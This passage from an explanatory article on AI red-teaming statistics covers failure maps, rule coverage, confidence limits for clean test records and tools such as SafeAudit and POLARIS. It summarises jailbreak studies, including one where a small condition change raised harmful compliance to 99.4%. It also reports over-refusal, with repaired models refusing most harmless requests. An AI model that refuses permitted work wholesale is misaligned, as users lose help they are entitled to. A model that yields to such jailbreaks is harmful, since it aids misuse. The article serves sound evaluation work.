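Failures fell sharply on all three models, including in languages missing from the training data. Over-refusal rose after the first stage and then fell, but Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless prompts as before. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Llama's score on a school mathematics test also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%.

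That training was broad, but one experiment suggests that a repair aimed at one kind of failure may not extend beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to make Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, resist jailbreaks. Each of three teams of agents tried to raise the model's score on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongReject. But when the researchers tried each team's winning method on three other tests of refusal, the average change was within three percentage points of zero, with one result improving and two getting worse.

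The largest apparent repairs often came from making the model refuse almost everything. On HarmBench, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Repairs worked more widely when the agents had to improve on several kinds of attack at once. For jailbreaks, the attacks were meaningless strings of characters, role-play and rewritten requests. The best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A developer who repairs only the top rule on a map may therefore fix less than one who trains on several regions together, though a benchmark is not the same as a region.

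None of these studies finds a weak region, trains the model on examples from it and then maps the whole model again. Zhang and colleagues propose something close to this, in which new searches and held-out prompts would follow the training, but they have not tried it, so there is little direct evidence on whether repairing one region moves failures to another.

A test of this would need a map of the other regions from before the repair, so that testers can tell whether the repair caused a new weakness or it was already there. The test would also need new prompts in the repaired region. Suppose the model fails on each misspelled role-play prompt 45% of the time. If a tester tries 100 and keeps the 45 that fail, only about 20 of those will fail again on the unchanged model, which looks like a repair of more than half the weakness. Finally, the test would need harmless misspelled role-play prompts,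 such as a badly typed request to play a pirate who gives sailing lessons, to check that the model still answers them.

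## How many of the failures do the rules account for?

A rule can hold up on new prompts, survive small changes in the data and still contain only a small share of the model's failures. Widening it takes in more failures, but also more prompts that the model handles well. In the invented data, a tester could start with the combination that fails most often and add the others in order:

| Region | Prompts | Failures | Precision | Rule coverage |
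|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play and misspelled | 100 | 45 | 45% | 45% |
| All role-play | 300 | 66 | 22% | 66% |
| Role-play or misspelled | 500 | 76 | 15.2% | 76% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

A rule that matches every prompt contains all the failures, so it is more useful to look at what each extension adds than at total coverage. Moving from the first row to the second adds 200 prompts and 21 failures. Adding 200 of the remaining prompts at random would add about 12 failures, so the extension is better than chance, but not by much.

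These figures take the grader's labels as correct. With the sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 5% used earlier, the error correction leaves about 59 true failures, about 47 of them on misspelled role-play. The narrow rule then contains 80% of the failures instead of 45%, because most of the false alarms fall on the 900 prompts outside it. The wider rule contains practically all of them. (Its estimate is 60, one more than the total, because the estimate for prompts without role-play comes out slightly below zero.)

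The 80% is uncertain because it depends on the grader's false-positive rate. If that rate is 3%, the narrow rule would cover 48 of about 80 true failures, or 60%. If it is 7%, the grader would produce about 63 false positives outside the rule's region, more than the 55 failures it recorded there, so the rule might cover every true failure.

### Failures that nobody found

Rule coverage is the share of recorded failures that a rule accounts for, so it leaves out any failure that no test prompt triggered. It also depends heavily on where the tester looked. The search described earlier, which spent 700 of its 1,000 prompts on misspelled role-play, would record about 335 failures, 315 of them in that region. The same rule for the same model would then have a coverage of 94% instead of 45%.

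Attackers that learn from their successes can narrow in this way without anyone intending it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs in which the variety of prompts aimed at the same harmful behaviour fell by 37% to 39% within 12 rounds, while the attack success rate stayed above its starting level. The prompts shifted towards hypothetical framing. The method partly explains the size of the drop, since the runs counted as finished once variety had fallen far enough, and the drop was smaller among prompts of similar length. Even so, a rule about hypothetical framing would probably cover a larger share of the failures from late rounds than from early ones, even if the target model stayed the same.

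A fairer check uses failures from another source, such as a fresh random sample or reports from outside testers. If outside testers report 40 failures and the rules account for 10 of them, coverage is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. Even this figure applies only to the kinds of failure those testers could find.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the tester sends the model 20 random prompts from one region and records no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 14%. A true rate of up to 14% is therefore compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence. For n prompts:

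upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

For more than about 30 prompts, 3/n is a good approximation, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

Each limit applies to one region. If a map has 100 regions and the model fails 14% of the time in each, about five will show no failures in 20 prompts and look safe. The limit also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches 90%, the limit for 20 prompts rises to about 15%. If it catches only 26%, as the best classifier did on two kinds of obfuscated Chinese query, the limit rises above 50%.

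A region with a low average can still contain unsafe prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the label of a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures favours the lower of two possible failure rates, one twice the other. After 520 prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Raising the odds tenfold takes 458 failure-free prompts for the first pair of rates and about 4,600 for the second. A test of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Both calculations assume that the prompts are roughly independent and resemble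 those the model will receive in use.

Kaur adds that with 520 prompts, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful response whenever the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. A tester would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and about three at 0.5%, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean record does.

The same reasoning applies to a search that finds nothing. Suppose a search breaks a weak model 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One failed search then multiplies the odds that the model is strong by nine. If the model's failure rate were either 0.1% or 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. If the search breaks both kinds of model 90% of the time, a failed search is no evidence. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and few testers know the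 real ones for their own search. They could estimate how often it breaks a weak model by training a known weakness into a copy of the model and counting how often the search finds it.

### Types of failure seen only once

A random sample contains some information about failures it missed. Suppose a person sorts the 100 failures in the invented data into types, such as "gives instructions in character" or "warns the user, then complies", and 12 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

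chance that the next prompt shows a new type = types seen once / prompts tested

Here it is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Since 10% of prompts fail, about 12% of future failures would belong to types missing from the data.

This works because we can treat a prompt removed at random from the 1,000 as the next one. It shows a new type of failure only if no other prompt shows the same type, which is true of 12 prompts.

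Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to ordinary software, with each user's encounter with a defect as one draw. They prefer it to a count of remaining defects because ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. (For a language model, a rare failure may still be the most important one if it is severe enough.)

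Despite the title, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, it averaged 8.1%, slightly above the true average of 7.7%, but it was at least as high as the true figure in only 57% of individual samples. A tester who needs a reliable upper limit has to add a margin for random variation between samples.

The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures into types. If they group the 12 rare ones under "other", no type occurs exactly once and the estimate falls to zero.

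Most importantly, the prompts must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and adaptive search breaks this assumption. When a search finds a new type of failure, it may generate 50 variations of the successful prompt. The type then no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls even though the search hasn't explored anywhere new. If an archive keeps only one prompt per type, the estimate is always 100%, because every type occurs exactly once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas rule out curated lists with one entry per bug for this reason.

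Software testers have already faced this problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each kind of program behaviour as a species, so that ecologists' methods for estimating undiscovered species could estimate undiscovered behaviour. In tests on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias even though the fuzzer adapted to its earlier results.

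A later and much less favourable study, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk of adaptive fuzzing. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on, so earlier results are a poor guide to later ones. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators for adaptive searches, but a red-teamer can avoid the problem by counting types only in a fresh random sample.

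Another method, capture–recapture, estimates the total number of failure types from the overlap between two independent tests. If one test finds 30 types, another finds 20, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60, of which the two tests have found 40. If both tests tend to find the same easy failures, though, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

### What a benchmark's rules leave uncovered

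A more direct approach is to enforce a set of rules and see what still goes wrong. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, did this for safety benchmarks that test agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or payment systems. The users in their new tests are harmless or ambiguous, not malicious. A typical failure might be a transfer of money to an outdated account number. Their tool, SafeAudit, works like this:

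1. **Extract rules.** For each test in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe action, phrased as "must" or "must not".
2. **Shorten the list.** A program selects a small set of rules that covers the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates.
3. **Write new tests.** A language model describes 25 ways in which a series of tool calls could go wrong, and turns each into 20 realistic scenarios.
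4. **Apply the rules.** The program adds them one at a time to the agent's instructions and reruns the tests that are still unsafe.
5. **Count the rest.** The uncovered rate is the number of tests that remain unsafe under all the rules, divided by all 500 tests.

Across 12 environments from three benchmarks, the uncovered rate for GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, ranged from 12.8% to 78.0%. For the stronger GPT-5, it ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% across five environments from one of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was left uncovered. But on the AgentHarm benchmark, the rate was below 20% in all four environments for all three models in the main comparison.

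The "20%" is also a share of all the generated tests, not of the unsafe behaviour, so a low uncovered rate can go with poor rule coverage. In the invented data, blocking all misspelled role-play would leave 55 of the 100 recorded failures. The rule would miss 55% of the failures, but the uncovered rate would be only 5.5% (55 of 1,000 tests).

The measure also depends on both gaps in the benchmark and the agent's ability to apply rules. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its skill at extending a rule to cases the rule doesn't mention. A weaker agent may ignore a rule that fits the case. In most environments, more than half of the remaining failures showed a pattern that wasn't in the benchmark's own tests. The others resembled something already in the benchmark, so a missing rule may not explain why they remained.

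As the researchers added tests, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. This could mean that SafeAudit had found most of the uncovered patterns, or only that its generator had stopped producing new ones. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure absolute completeness, because the possible unsafe interactions are unlimited.

Testers could check the rules in a failure map in a similar way. They would exclude every prompt that matches a rule, then have people or a generator that has not seen the rules look for failures among the rest. If failures are still easy to find, the map is incomplete, even if its rule coverage is high.

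### Tests derived from written policy

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, start from what developers and governments prohibit. Their tool, POLARIS, takes 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. It splits them into single rules, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two, and writes each as a logical formula of this form:

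if certain people, objects and actions occur together, then the request violates rule R

POLARIS then joins the people, objects and actions from all the formulas into a network, merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and adds plausible links. A random path through the network can combine several prohibitions, and a language model turns the path into a prompt with a realistic setting. Producing 28,660 prompts cost about $70.

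Lu and colleagues report 100% "policy clause coverage", which means that POLARIS wrote at least one violating prompt for every clause. A tester can therefore trace each prompt to a clause and see whether any clause has no test. But full coverage is weak evidence of safety. If a clause has one prompt and the model refuses it, the true failure rate for that clause could still be as high as 95% by the formula for clean records. Also, only 92.9% of the prompts met the requirement to violate a policy.

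A second measure compares POLARIS with existing benchmarks. It counts a benchmark prompt as covered if POLARIS has written one close enough in meaning, and gives more weight to unusual prompts. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as close:

| Benchmark | Strict cutoff | Middle cutoff | Loose cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 45% | 74% | 93% |
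| SOS-Bench | 9% | 54% | 95% |

The paper highlights the loose cutoff, where coverage is above 90% for most benchmarks. It is hard to say which column is right without checking whether people would consider such prompts equivalent.

Lu and colleagues also count failures instead of calculating a rate, because they want to find as many as possible. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, POLARIS found 13,722 failures on Mistral-7B, an old open model, and AdvBench found 218. But AdvBench has only 520 prompts, so 42% of them produced a failure. POLARIS's count is higher partly because it used many more prompts.

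Lu and colleagues acknowledge that POLARIS can't be better than the policies it starts from, because every test comes from a written rule. POLARIS generates no prompts for a harm that no policy mentions. The current version also tests only single messages, so it would miss a model that refuses at first and gives in after a few more messages.

### Features, clauses and actual use

| Coverage of | 100% means | What it can miss |
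|---|---|---|
| Features | The tester tried every combination of recorded features | Features that nobody recorded |
| Policy clauses | Every written prohibition has at least one prompt | Harms outside the policies, and ways of asking that the generator doesn't use |
| Actual use | All real requests fall in combinations that the tester has tested enough | Changes in what users ask, including attackers who learn where the model is weak |

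ASTRAL's criterion, which requires a prompt for every combination of its three features, belongs in the first row. A test can be broad by one standard and narrow by another. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It used 7,826 harmful requests in 10 categories and 55 subcategories, but only four families of attack.

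To measure coverage of actual use, a tester needs to know how common each combination is among real requests. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, add up the shares of all the combinations with too few examples:

blind-spot mass = Σ P(z), over every combination z with fewer than τ examples

P(z) is the share of real use with combination z, and τ is the minimum number of examples. Suppose τ is 20 for the invented data. Each of the four combinations has at least 100 prompts, so the blind-spot mass is zero. If the tester also splits each combination evenly by ten types of harm and five languages, the same 1,000 prompts fall into 200 combinations of two to ten prompts each, and the blind-spot mass is 100%.

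Pal and colleagues found the same effect in data from movement sensors and hospital records. When they divided the data finely, about 95% of it fell in categories with fewer than five examples. Merging categories can only lower this figure, so a coarse feature list gives a lower bound on the share of actual use that has too few tests. The 95% may also be too low, because they estimated each category's share from the same data, which gives no weight to categories that never appeared.

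A rule's coverage also depends on how common each type of request is in actual use. If misspelled role-play made up 1% of the harmful requests to a service instead of 10%, and the failure rates stayed the same, the rule would cover only about 7% of recorded failures instead of 45%. Most failures would come from ordinary requests, even though their failure rate is low. The rule's share could rise quickly if attackers learned that misspelled role-play worked.

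### Failures outside the feature list

Suppose all 1,000 prompts in the invented data are in English, and the model complies with 60% of harmful requests in Welsh. The map would still show full space coverage, and no rule could include Welsh as a condition, because language is not on the feature list. The Good–Turing estimate would also miss these failures, because the generator writes only English. Another 10,000 English prompts would make every figure on the map more precise but would not reveal the problem.

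An unrecorded condition can affect the results more than everything on the list. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, published by the research organisation FAR.AI) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% when one condition was changed. A tester who sent only direct requests could have covered every type of harm and every policy clause and still concluded that the model almost always refuses.

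Testers can't list every feature they missed, but they can list what they kept the same throughout the test, such as the language, the number of messages, the developer's instructions, the available tools and the randomness of the output. Changing one of these and trying just 20 random requests would probably reveal a failure rate of 60%, since the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 90 million. If the failure rate were 2%, the same 20 requests would produce no failures about two thirds of the time.
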